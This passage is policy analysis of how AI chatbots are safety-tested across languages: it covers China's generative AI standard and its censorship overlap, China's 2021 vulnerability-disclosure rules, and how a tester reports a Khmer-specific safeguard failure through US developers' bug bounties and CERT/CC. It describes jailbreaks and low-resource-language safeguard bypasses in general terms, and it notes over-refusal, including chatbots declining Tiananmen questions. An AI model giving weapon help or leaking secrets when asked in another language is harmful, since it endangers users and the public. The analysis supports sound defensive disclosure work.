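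The refusal tests have the same weakness. A service can refuse 15 of 300 harmless questions and still pass. If the questions are divided equally between ten languages and all 15 refusals are in one language, the service refuses half of the harmless questions from that language's speakers.

For automated testing, Appendix B recommends at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week, but sets no language requirement for them or for the classifiers. A list written only in Chinese characters would match nothing in an answer in Tibetan script, so the software could count harmful Tibetan answers as safe. Similarly, the Hindi word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged nothing in Latin letters. Human reviewers who read Tibetan could catch the error, but the standard does not require reviewers to know the languages they check.

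The standard requires a provider to have several sources of training data for each language, and an assessor checks how many there are. It has no equivalent check on answers, although the drafters could have required answers to be checked by language too.

Applying the 90% mark to each language separately would close most of this gap. It would require more questions and more reviewers, particularly in languages with few qualified people. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that a provider needs about 200 cases per language to detect a 10-point gap, so ten languages would require 2,000 answers, twice the minimum for each of the two tests. A stricter rule would also give a provider a reason to drop a small language from its official list, unless the regulator required tests in every language the service works in.

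### Tibetan, Uyghur, Cantonese and Classical Chinese

How the standard applies to China's own languages depends on the meaning of "supported" and "language". Tibetan and Uyghur, for example, have unrelated vocabularies and scripts, and someone who reads only Mandarin cannot judge an answer in either. A service that officially supports both should have test questions in each, but the standard lets the provider decide how many.

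The provider may also struggle to find enough training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy" by the standard's definition. A company with only two Tibetan sources would no longer have several if one failed this check. It could look for more Tibetan text, but dropping the language would be cheaper.

Appendix B gives "Chinese" as an example of a language without explaining whether it includes Cantonese or Classical Chinese, so a provider could count both as Chinese. Classical Chinese was the main written language of China for about two thousand years, but its grammar and vocabulary differ greatly from those of modern Chinese. A model's results in modern Chinese are therefore weak evidence about its safeguards in the classical language. The joint tests by safety institutes found a similar problem with Cantonese, as one of the models often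 answered Cantonese prompts in Mandarin.

The rules on training data may affect Cantonese too. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word they translate as "foreign" also covers material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A provider that uses such material must combine it "reasonably" with mainland sources. Hong Kong is a major source of written Cantonese, so a developer training a model to recognise threats or insults in everyday Cantonese would depend heavily on text that the standard treats as foreign.

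A model's knowledge of a culture and its safety in that culture's language also need separate tests. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's ethnic groups and customs, but a provider could write every question about Tibetan customs in Mandarin. Good results would suggest that the model can tell Mandarin readers about Tibet, but would not show whether it gives safe medical advice in Tibetan.

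Users cannot easily check any of this. The standard requires a provider to disclose the service's limitations, but not its pass rate or its results in each language. Outside researchers can run their own tests on services they can access, as Zhang and colleagues did with DeepSeek's models.

### Local safety and censorship in the same test

The standard contains more local knowledge than a translated foreign test would. It covers discrimination by region of origin, occupation and health as well as by sex, age and ethnicity. The bank of questions that a model is expected to answer must also have at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including Chinese beliefs, customs, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying for the country. A model that refuses every question mentioning an ethnic group or religion would fail, although a cautious developer might consider refusal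 the safest choice.

China's list comes from people who know the country, which addresses a weakness of safeguards designed abroad. For example, the US test that IMDA adapted did not include caste. China's list can catch an insult to people from a particular province that a foreign reviewer would not notice.

Other categories cover threats to the political order, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and separatism. Each needs at least 50 questions, while harm to a person's physical or mental health needs only 20. Each type of discrimination also needs 50, so the higher minimum is not limited to political subjects, but the weighting suggests that the drafters care more about a model's politics than its medical advice.

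Evidence from outside the standard supports the censorship reading. In CSET's translation of a draft companion standard for training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the translators note that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. Zou and Zhang, academics in law and journalism, find that the Interim Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise all expected the regulators' own tests to concentrate on content.

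Euronews reported that the rules had led the most popular Chinese chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three chatbots in simplified Chinese, with the accounts' location set to New York. All three repeated official positions on China's political system and territorial claims. Since the test used only one language, it does not show whether the chatbots would do the same in Tibetan or English.

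The limit on refusals fits both readings, because it stops companies from blocking harmless questions about Chinese life and also discourages them from avoiding politics altogether. According to a 2024 press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, CAC introduced limits on how many questions a model could decline during the tests. Answers about China's political system must still avoid harming the national image, so a model may pass by giving the government's account where it would otherwise have refused.

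Better testing in Uyghur or Tibetan would probably have mixed effects. If providers had to reach 90% in each language, speakers might get safer health advice and fewer ethnic slurs. But the same test would measure how well the model avoided content that the authorities regard as separatist. Native speakers could judge whether an answer is insulting or medically dangerous, but the state would still decide which political opinions count as flaws.

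Other governments could copy the useful parts of the standard without the political ones. Locally written questions, separate tests for excessive refusal and an assessment before release would work with almost any list of harms. The Chinese example shows that a government with the power to block a chatbot for dangerous medical advice could also use it to block political opinions, so it matters who writes the list and whether users can challenge it.

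### Foreign services in China and Chinese models abroad

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the company is based. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, CAC can have other agencies use "technical measures" against it. This protects the regulator's control of the market but does little to help a foreign developer fix a model that works badly in Chinese.

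The February 2024 document also required companies in China that built on someone else's foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath a service, to use only models that the authorities had on file. This effectively ruled out unfiled foreign models, even open-weight ones, for public services. The final standard omits this rule, but companies may still not be free to use any foreign model, because the Interim Measures still require foundation models from "lawful sources".

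These rules largely do not cover Chinese models used outside the mainland. The Interim Measures exclude companies that develop a model but do not offer it to the mainland public, and Chambers notes that mainland cybersecurity law does not apply in Hong Kong. A Cantonese speaker there or a Hausa speaker in Kano who uses a Chinese open-weight model may benefit from safety training done for the Chinese market, but neither can rely on the standard to require testing in their language. Bit Wise suggests that the effort of filing may lead some companies to launch products overseas first.

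Chinese experts have recently paid more attention to the misuse of models that anyone can download. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster says version 3.0, from September 2026, continues the same approach and recommends technical and governance measures. A recommendation does not oblige developers to test open models in the languages of the countries where people download them.

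### How strictly the rules apply

The number of filed services has grown quickly. CAC's figure for August 2024 was 190 models, according to Bit Wise, and MLex gives 748 services by the end of 2025. CAC announced another 48 for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert recorded 72 more for March and April, which brings the total to 868.

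Regulators already had trouble keeping up in 2024, when one lawyer told Bit Wise that CAC was considering thorough checks only for higher-risk models. Testing every service in every language would add greatly to the work and require officials or contractors who can judge those languages. Developers and safety institutes are also short of such people.

After launch, CAC can act against a provider under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, which refers to penalties in other laws and also allows warnings, public criticism and orders to correct a problem. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the penalties for breaches of cybersecurity duties. Chambers nevertheless describes CAC's usual approach to enforcing cybersecurity and data rules as "soft", relying on informal inquiries,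 private talks and inspections, with only occasional penalties.

CSET's translators question how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The language clause may be especially easy to neglect, because it is in a reference appendix and a weak result in one language need not affect the overall score. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator has ever held back a service because of its answers in a particular language.

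## China's rules on reporting security flaws

Under China's safety standard, a company must test its own chatbot and accept complaints about it. A separate regulation, the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, covers people who look for flaws in other companies' products. China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued it in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and Chambers still lists it as in force in 2026.

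The regulation covers flaws in hardware and software that attackers can exploit. It is unclear whether a chatbot's dangerous answer in Uyghur or Classical Chinese counts as such a flaw. If it does, the regulation allows a researcher in China to report it to the foreign developer but not to a foreign safety institute.

### What companies and researchers must do

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sets out the duties of each group. Most fall on the provider, the company that supplies the product. Article 5 requires it to keep a channel open for reports of flaws and to store records of those reports for at least six months. When the provider learns of a flaw, it must check it, assess the possible damage and fix it promptly.

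Article 7 also gives the provider two days to report the flaw to the NVDB, a platform that the industry ministry runs. The deadline applies only to the report, and the repair may take longer.

If the flaw is in another company's component, the provider must also notify that company. If its customers need to install an update or take other precautions, the provider must warn them and help where necessary. Suppose these rules cover language models, and a company finds that its Tibetan health app gives dangerous advice because of a fault in the underlying model. The company would have to tell the model's developer, who would have to warn other businesses that use the model. Under the New Delhi commitments and Singapore's challenges, a deployer has no such duty and can fix its own app without telling anyone.

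A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), according to Duan and Xie's 2021 summary. The regulation encourages but does not require providers to reward people who report flaws.

People and organisations that search for flaws may not publish them until the provider has taken steps to fix them. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw jointly with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which control publication. They may not exaggerate a flaw or release tools made for exploiting it, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish. Researchers in other countries usually wait for a fix too, but many publish if the company does nothing for long enough.

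Finally, they may not give unpublished information about a flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, noted that a researcher can therefore still tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the product's maker knows about it or has a fix.)

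### Who has to report

Press accounts disagree about whether researchers must report flaws to the government. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* stated that anyone in China who finds a flaw must report it. *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations* (Paganini, 2021) applied the two-day deadline to "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed. The USCC, a US congressional commission, took a similar view in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022).

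These accounts describe a broader reporting duty than the regulation imposes. Only providers must report flaws to the industry ministry. Network operators, which run systems rather than supply products, have to check for and repair flaws, but Duan and Xie list no duty to report them. Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes, "encourages" organisations and individuals to report flaws. According to Duan and Xie, the regulation encourages them to tell the provider and report to the NVDB and three other state databases.

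The difference has limited practical effect. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, points out that a researcher who tells only the provider starts the provider's two-day deadline for reporting to the ministry. The ministry therefore learns of the flaw as long as the provider is subject to the rules and follows them.

One case suggests that the authorities may expect more than the regulation requires. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used software that another organisation maintains. In a footnote, Cary and Del Rosso treat this as a sign that people who find flaws in other organisations' code may also have to report them, although they conclude that the regulation does not expressly require independent researchers to do so. Alibaba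 Cloud is a large company that may have used Log4j in its own products, so the case is weak evidence about whether individuals must report. It would still give a cautious researcher a reason to report.

### How state security bodies can see the reports

Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens to a report after it reaches the NVDB. The regulation requires the industry ministry to share the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. CNCERT runs its own database and distributes information from it to partner organisations. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Beijing TopSec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem.

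Cary and Del Rosso make a strong case that organisations involved in hacking have access to the reports, based on the regulation's text, the database's own rules and published lists of members. The evidence that these organisations use the reports for attacks is less direct. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more zero-days after the regulation took effect and called the regulation a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT's database for industrial control systems published only ten flaws in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. They suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to manufacturers. One foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but receiving none that others had found in them.

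The researchers could not confirm which companies can read the reports in the NVDB, because it admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. They also did not trace any attack to a report that a company had filed under the 2021 rules.

Intelligence officials also get software flaws more directly, through another database, CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs. Its 151 partner companies had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year between them, a minimum that Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules, not from actual submissions. Leaked chats from the Chinese security company i-Soon point to a third source, a Chinese hacking contest called the Tianfu Cup. In the chats, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the contest (Insurance Journal, 2025).

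The Chinese government gives a defensive reason for the rules. The first article of a 2019 draft listed prompt repair and better protection as its aims (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). According to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), the provider's duties in the final version are meant to ensure that flaws are repaired promptly and published reasonably, and that users get help protecting themselves. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system can help with defence. The ministry has a team that helps the makers of mobile apps fix flaws, and security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a fix was ready. The same report can help with either defence or attack, since a security company and a hacker need much the same information.

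Wider access to a report is particularly risky when the flaw is a language gap. Exploiting an ordinary software flaw often takes technical skill, but someone who learns that a chatbot gives dangerous help in a certain language may need only a translation to get that help. Until the developer fixes the model, each additional reader could misuse the report.

### Does a harmful answer count as a vulnerability?

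The regulation applies to "network products", including software, so it probably covers AI applications. It is harder to say which of their faults are security vulnerabilities. A bug that lets an attacker crash an application clearly is one. An app that reveals a secret in Khmer, as one did in Singapore's 2026 challenge, probably has one too, because it fails to protect information. A chatbot that omits a health warning in Tibetan is a less clear case, because nobody has broken into anything and the software may be working as its engineers designed it.

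The best evidence that the rules cover AI comes from the ministry's platform, the NVDB. Cary and Del Rosso counted five specialised databases under it in 2023, none of them for AI. By August 2026 there was a sixth, for AI products, according to ITBear科技资讯's *覆盖车联网、信创、AI等领域，360入选工信部六大漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026). A security company's announcement, 中华网's *聚铭网络成功入选工信部NVDB通用网络产品安全漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026), describes the platform as strictly implementing the 2021 regulation. The ministry therefore seems to treat AI products as network products, though neither article explains whether the AI database accepts reports of harmful answers or only of conventional software flaws.

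The same doubt applies to other databases. A separate National AI Security Vulnerability Database named its first technical support organisations in September 2026, according to 新浪网's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). CNNVD had warned in April of a surge in AI-related flaws, which Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) connected with worries about OpenClaw, an AI agent. An agent with access to files and accounts can have serious flaws unrelated to what its model refuses to say.

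A public testing campaign in China in 2025 used a broader idea of a flaw. Its testers found 281 flaws, of which 177 (63%) were specific to language models rather than ordinary software bugs. But such flaws do not always involve harmful content, for example when a model reveals its hidden instructions. The totals also do not show whether anyone tested in Tibetan, Uyghur or Classical Chinese, or how many flaws the companies fixed.

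In December 2026, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported on its inspections of AI services that companies had already filed or registered. In its statement, published in 每日经济新闻 as *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the bureau told companies to guard equally against "AI-specific" and general vulnerabilities, using the same Chinese word for "vulnerability", *loudong*, as the 2021 regulation. This supports the broad reading, but the bureau also treated information security, network security and data security as separate areas. It complained that most companies focused on making models say fewer wrong things and could not show that they controlled how people used the output and data. If harmful answers belong to information security, they may fall outside a regulation on the security of network products.

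The bureau's statement also affects companies that build on someone else's model. The bureau described filing as a condition of market entry, not proof of safety, and said that a company offering its own service to the public must complete its own registration and safety assessment. The maker of the Tibetan health app therefore could not rely on the developer's filing, though the bureau did not say which languages the assessment should cover.

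The 2023 Interim Measures already require providers to correct and report illegal content, so stretching the 2021 regulation to cover the same failures is arguably unnecessary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that helps run the NVDB, also considers older security rules a poor fit for AI. Its 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, describes AI risks as harder to test for than conventional ones and traditional management methods as difficult to adapt. Outside China, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that many model failures do not meet the definition used by CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws.

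Chinese AI companies report conventional flaws. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, lists 2,436 flaws in its public "disclosure ledger" (*披露账本*) but has published only 53 of them. The six on the ledger's front page are ordinary software faults in products such as Linux and Apple's Safari browser, and none concerns a model's output. Five of the six have CNNVD numbers, so flaws in foreign products enter the Chinese system.

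Even if a harmful answer counts as a vulnerability, the duty to report within two days may not apply to every chatbot. A company that offers a chatbot only through a website could argue that it operates a system rather than supplying a product. The 2019 draft's statement of purpose mentioned products, services and systems, but the final title mentions only products. As an operator, the company would still have to repair the flaw but might not have to report it. An open-weight model looks more like a product, because customers download it and run it themselves.

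As of early December 2026, none of these agencies appears to have published a definition that settles what counts as a security flaw. A data leak probably qualifies, an insult that only local people recognise probably doesn't, and dangerous advice is harder to classify. A researcher who guesses wrong could be fined, so the uncertainty alone may discourage people from sharing what they find.

### A flaw that only a reader of Classical Chinese would notice

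Suppose a historian in Beijing studies how chatbots handle old medical texts. She asks an American company's model, in Classical Chinese, about a remedy whose recipe lists a poison by its ancient name. The model recommends the remedy as harmless, although it gives a proper warning when she asks in modern Chinese. Most people who read only modern Chinese would see nothing wrong with the answer.

Whom she may tell before the flaw becomes public depends on whether it counts as a network product vulnerability.

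| Recipient | If the flaw counts | If it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign safety institute | No | Yes |
| Another foreign developer whose model may have the same flaw | Only about a flaw in its own model | Yes |
| A Chinese developer whose model may have the same flaw | Yes | Yes |
| China's industry ministry | Yes, and the regulation encourages it | Yes, but the regulation does not apply |
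| The general public | Not before the developer acts, unless the ministries agree | Yes |

The right-hand column covers only this regulation, and other Chinese laws could still restrict the historian. The left-hand column also has exceptions. Duan and Xie list the overseas ban among the duties of people engaged in discovering, collecting and disclosing flaws, not those of the general public. A historian who came across the answer by accident might therefore escape the ban, but this one tests chatbots as part of her research, so she would be unwise to count on it.

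The ban makes it difficult to warn other foreign developers. If the historian tests a second company's model and finds the same fault, she can report it to that company. She can't add that the first company's model has the fault too, because the second company did not make that model. If she has not tested the second model, she has nothing she can report to its developer, because her details concern the first company's product. Each developer may then treat its own case as isolated, even though the cause could be a weakness that many models share.

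The overseas ban would not apply to telling a Chinese developer about the flaw, but if the developer confirmed the flaw in its own model, it would probably have to notify the ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso describe this requirement as applying to companies that do business in China, so the American company might be able to repair its model without informing the Chinese government if it does no business there.

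The same problem could arise in international testing. Chinese experts took part in Singapore's 2024 challenge, and a Chinese organisation was a partner in the second challenge. Under the broad reading, a tester in China could break the rules by sending IMDA details of an unrepaired flaw in a commercial model, even if the organisers had asked for them. IMDA is a foreign organisation and would not be the product's provider.

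If the American company ignores the historian's message, she could report the flaw to the NVDB or ask the ministries to allow early publication. But neither the NVDB nor the ministries can easily make a company with no business in China retrain its model. A foreign safety institute might have better contacts at the company, but under the broad reading of the rules, she is not allowed to send the institute the details.

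Under both readings of the rules, the developer is the only foreign recipient a researcher can tell everything, so a cautious researcher would write to nobody else abroad. If the company's staff cannot read Classical Chinese, they can ask a specialist to check her claim. She cannot send the unpublished details to a colleague at a foreign university for a second opinion, even if that colleague is one of the few people able to give one.

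## Reporting a language-specific flaw to a foreign developer

China's ban on sending unpublished flaws overseas does not apply to a tester in Cambodia, but she still has to get a foreign company to read her report, believe it and act on it. For ordinary software flaws, security researchers have a well-established practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. The leading US developers follow this practice for their software, but they mostly handle harmful answers separately and promise less to the people who report them.

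OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, according to its policy on numbering flaws for the CVE catalogue. Its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. While engineers work on a fix, OpenAI keeps the report confidential and asks the researcher to do the same. Once there is a fix or a good enough stopgap, the two sides agree on when to publish, and OpenAI credits the researcher if she wants. The CVE number helps everyone else know they are discussing the same flaw.

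The policy does not cover what OpenAI's models say or do.

### Why harmful answers fit the procedure badly

Suppose the tester, who works in Phnom Penh, asks an American chatbot for help making an illegal weapon, 20 times in English and 20 times in Khmer. It refuses every time in English but helps six times in Khmer. These figures are invented, but answers do vary in this way. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, a Khmer question that drew out a secret in one run failed to do so in another.

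Many software bugs appear every time someone follows the right steps. The Khmer failure appears about 30% of the time, so a developer can easily miss it. If an employee tries the request three times, the chance of seeing only refusals is

(1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.34

The employee would need nine tries for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

If one company's chatbot fails in Khmer, a rival's may well fail too, because every developer has the same shortage of Khmer text to train on. A bug in a company's code, by contrast, usually affects only products that contain that code.

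It is also harder to tell when the flaw is gone. Retraining the model on Khmer examples might do nothing for Lao, or might make the model refuse harmless questions in Khmer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results suggest that one company's fix may fail on another's model.

In 2023, OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping such flaws out of its bug bounty. It wrote that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget. This is fair when the fix is retraining. But a developer can also put a Khmer filter around the model, which is much more direct, though it leaves the underlying weakness in place.

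### Where the report goes

The tester first has to find out where to send the report. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty terms covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes harmful content. Anthropic asks people to report harmful content by email instead, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. Its page on voluntary commitments, updated in July, gives users a different email address for safety issues. The tester could reasonably write to both addresses.

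Google wants people to use the feedback button inside the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model. This is an advantage over an email that leaves out the version. But Kotsovinos and Flynn do not mention replying to the person who pressed the button, and a tester who reached the model through another company's app may not have a Google button.

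OpenAI comes closest to treating the Khmer failure like a software flaw. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but a plain request in Khmer may not count as one, since the tester used no trick. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and specific steps would fix them. The tester can show the harm, but because she cannot see how OpenAI trained the model, the most specific step she can suggest may be a better Khmer filter.

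OpenAI also excludes answers that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It doesn't specify the language of the search, though a Khmer search may turn up much less than an English one. OpenAI could reasonably reply that foreign attackers who can translate a request into Khmer can also search in English, but that reply doesn't cover people who read only Khmer.

Tencent, a Chinese developer, publishes its bounty terms in English. Its *Bounty Policy*, updated in November 2025, lists its chatbot, Yuanbao, as a core product. Tencent accepts reports of reproducible problems that substantially affect users' security. The flaws listed as the main concern are all conventional, such as faulty access controls, and the policy neither includes nor excludes harmful answers. If Tencent accepted a report of a language-specific flaw as a vulnerability, it might have to notify China's industry ministry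 within two days.

DeepSeek offered even less guidance when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed it in December 2025. The center's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero on each of three items: a public bounty that covers the model, a clear process for reporting flaws, and a policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

### Who gets paid

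Under these terms the tester will probably earn nothing. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety report, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, but the top rewards are for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes. If the report is about an attacker's text taking over a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. That threshold does not apply to harmful answers. If it did, the Khmer failure would miss it because it occurs only 30% of the time, although someone who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once.

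Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of AI flaws but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's 2025 article *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Tencent sets every reward at its own discretion.

Developers pay researchers for finding some kinds of harmful answers. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward in a private programme on biological risks to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher has to be admitted to the programme and find a "universal" jailbreak, one method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of test questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar contest in 2025 for filters that the company had not yet released. A single weak answer in Khmer would not qualify for either.

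These contests weaken the argument that harmful answers don't suit a bounty. Companies define, reproduce and pay for such flaws when they consider the danger great enough. They could do the same for language gaps by publishing a fixed set of requests and paying anyone who shows that a model handles them much worse in some language than in English.

Bounty programs would need to change the common rule, used by Anthropic and Tencent, of paying one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Under this rule, a tester who found a failure in Khmer might earn nothing for checking Lao and Burmese, even though the developer would need to know about all three.

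Pay matters because outsiders do this work in their own time. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, Piao, Li and Woods point out that repairing AI flaws depends on vendors receiving and rewarding reports.

### A Khmer flaw described in English

Anthropic asks for security reports in English in the contact file it publishes for researchers. Because the file covers security flaws, the request may not apply to reports of harmful answers, but the company gives no other guidance on language. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's contact file lists no preferred language.

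Software flaws can reasonably be reported in English because the code is the same everywhere, but the person who opens the email about the Khmer failure probably cannot read the evidence. Machine translation might turn a dangerous instruction into a vague one, or make a refusal look like help. The tester should therefore send her own translation, an explanation of why the answer is dangerous, and the original Khmer as text that staff can paste into the model. She should also give the number of tries in each language, the date, the model version and the settings.

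A Khmer speaker whose English is weak may want a chatbot to draft her report. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written bounty reports that are false or theoretical. A report of a genuine, well-documented flaw should not be closed under that rule, but an employee who can't read Khmer may struggle to tell a genuine report from an invented one.

The developer then needs one of the few people who read Khmer and can judge whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon. For a less technical harm, such as fraud, the developer could hire two or three Khmer speakers for an afternoon. An automated judge would be cheaper, but the safety institutes found such judges less reliable.

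### Lawsuits, suspended accounts and countries under sanctions

To measure a failure rate, the tester has to ask for something dangerous again and again, so the developer's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish her from a criminal.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow its terms in good faith, and it alone decides whether someone has done so. This is more than many companies offer, but it is unclear how well the promise covers the Khmer case. Anthropic excludes harmful content from the bounty, and its terms don't expressly extend the promise to people who report such content by email. It also asks researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a model can fail, but a researcher needs dozens to show that it fails more often in Khmer.

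The terms do not mention suspension. A tester who is safe from a lawsuit could still lose her account, along with the conversations she needs as evidence and any chance of checking the fix. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty mentions neither lawsuits nor suspension, though the programme otherwise follows the rules of the company's older security bounty. Tencent's bounty policy contains no promise about legal action.

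Some testers cannot take part because of where they live. Anthropic excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of "any country that has been sanctioned by the United States Government". It is unclear whether this includes countries where only a few people or companies are sanctioned. Tencent will not pay people covered by trade sanctions or embargoes, and warns that overseas payments take longer.

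Such rules have an obvious legal purpose when a developer pays for reports, but they make much less sense for an unpaid warning. If a model gives dangerous help in a language spoken mainly in a sanctioned country, the rules exclude most of the people best able to notice. A developer could keep the restriction on payment while promising to read reports from anywhere and not to sue the people who send them.

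### Who confirms the repair

If the developer retrains the model, somebody who knows Khmer has to test it again. None of the four companies' published terms gives that task to the person who reported the flaw. Anthropic promises to make its best efforts to keep the reporter informed about a security vulnerability, but an informed reporter may still be unable to check the fix.

A few refusals prove little. If the repaired model refuses all n repeats of a request, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

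1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 refusals in a row this is about 14%, so the flaw might have shrunk by only half. About 300 refusals in a row would bring the figure down to 1%. At two minutes per Khmer answer, reading them would take ten hours. The result would apply only to that wording of the request. The tester would also have to ask the model some harmless questions, in case the developer had simply made it refuse more often.

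This is too much to ask of a volunteer, particularly one whose account may be suspended after 300 requests for help with a weapon. The developer could give her a protected test account and pay her by the hour. It could also pay another Khmer speaker to check the repair, since that person would have no stake in the original complaint.

### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues from machine learning, software security, law and other fields proposed a way round many of these difficulties in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended standard reports for AI flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. They wanted developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws, as companies with bug bounties do for software, and to protect the people who report them from legal action. They also called for shared infrastructure to send each report to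 everyone the flaw might affect.

A standard report form would help the tester in Phnom Penh most at the beginning. If the form asked for the original text, a translation, the number of tries and a comparison with English, she would know what to collect. The developer could then rank her report against others without starting from scratch, but would still need to find someone who reads Khmer.

Developers have since moved partway towards the proposal. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty accepts problems that its security bounty would have rejected. Google combined its rules on AI flaws in a single programme and explained where to report the flaws it excludes. Anthropic has its promise on legal action. But the bounties still exclude most harmful answers, so they lack the broad scope that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A report to one company also does not automatically reach the others.

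### One flaw, several companies

Suppose the tester finds the same failure in a second chatbot. Anthropic's terms allow her to report a similar flaw to another company, but Anthropic asks her not to tell any third party that its own model has the flaw until it confirms in writing that she may. In practice, she has to test each model herself and file separate reports in different formats.

Developers could pass the warning on themselves. Anyone who reports a flaw to Anthropic's bounty gives the company the right to share the details with others where that helps to fix it, but Anthropic does not promise to do so. OpenAI keeps software reports within the company and its "relevant partners". Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already share information through it, and Anthropic reports that the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include outside parties. It is unclear whether a university or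 charity in Phnom Penh could join.

National cyber response teams have more experience of reporting flaws to foreign developers than anyone else. They take in reports of software flaws, contact all the companies concerned and publish a notice once the companies have had a chance to respond. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a US team that works under the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about two methods that each got past the safeguards of several chatbots with almost identical wording. The first worked on services from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral. Two people had reported the methods, and CERT/CC recorded that various companies had responded and changed their services.

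The team reached DeepSeek, which had no clear public process for such reports. DeepSeek replied that the model had made up the supposedly secret information in the example, so it considered the case a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its protection. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek among the affected services, but the product data attached to the notice record its products as not affected by the first method. Even with an experienced coordinator, the two sides did not fully agree on whether there was a vulnerability.

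The same arrangement could work for the Khmer failure, although the notice did not concern any particular language. Cambodia's response team, CamCERT, has staff who can read the answers, so it could check the tester's claim and translate it. Its American counterpart, CERT/CC, has contacts at the companies and could send the report to every developer at once. Both teams would have to accept that handling harmful answers is part of their work. A team used to software may consider dangerous instructions close enough to a security flaw but reject a report about false medical advice.

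### The Paris Call

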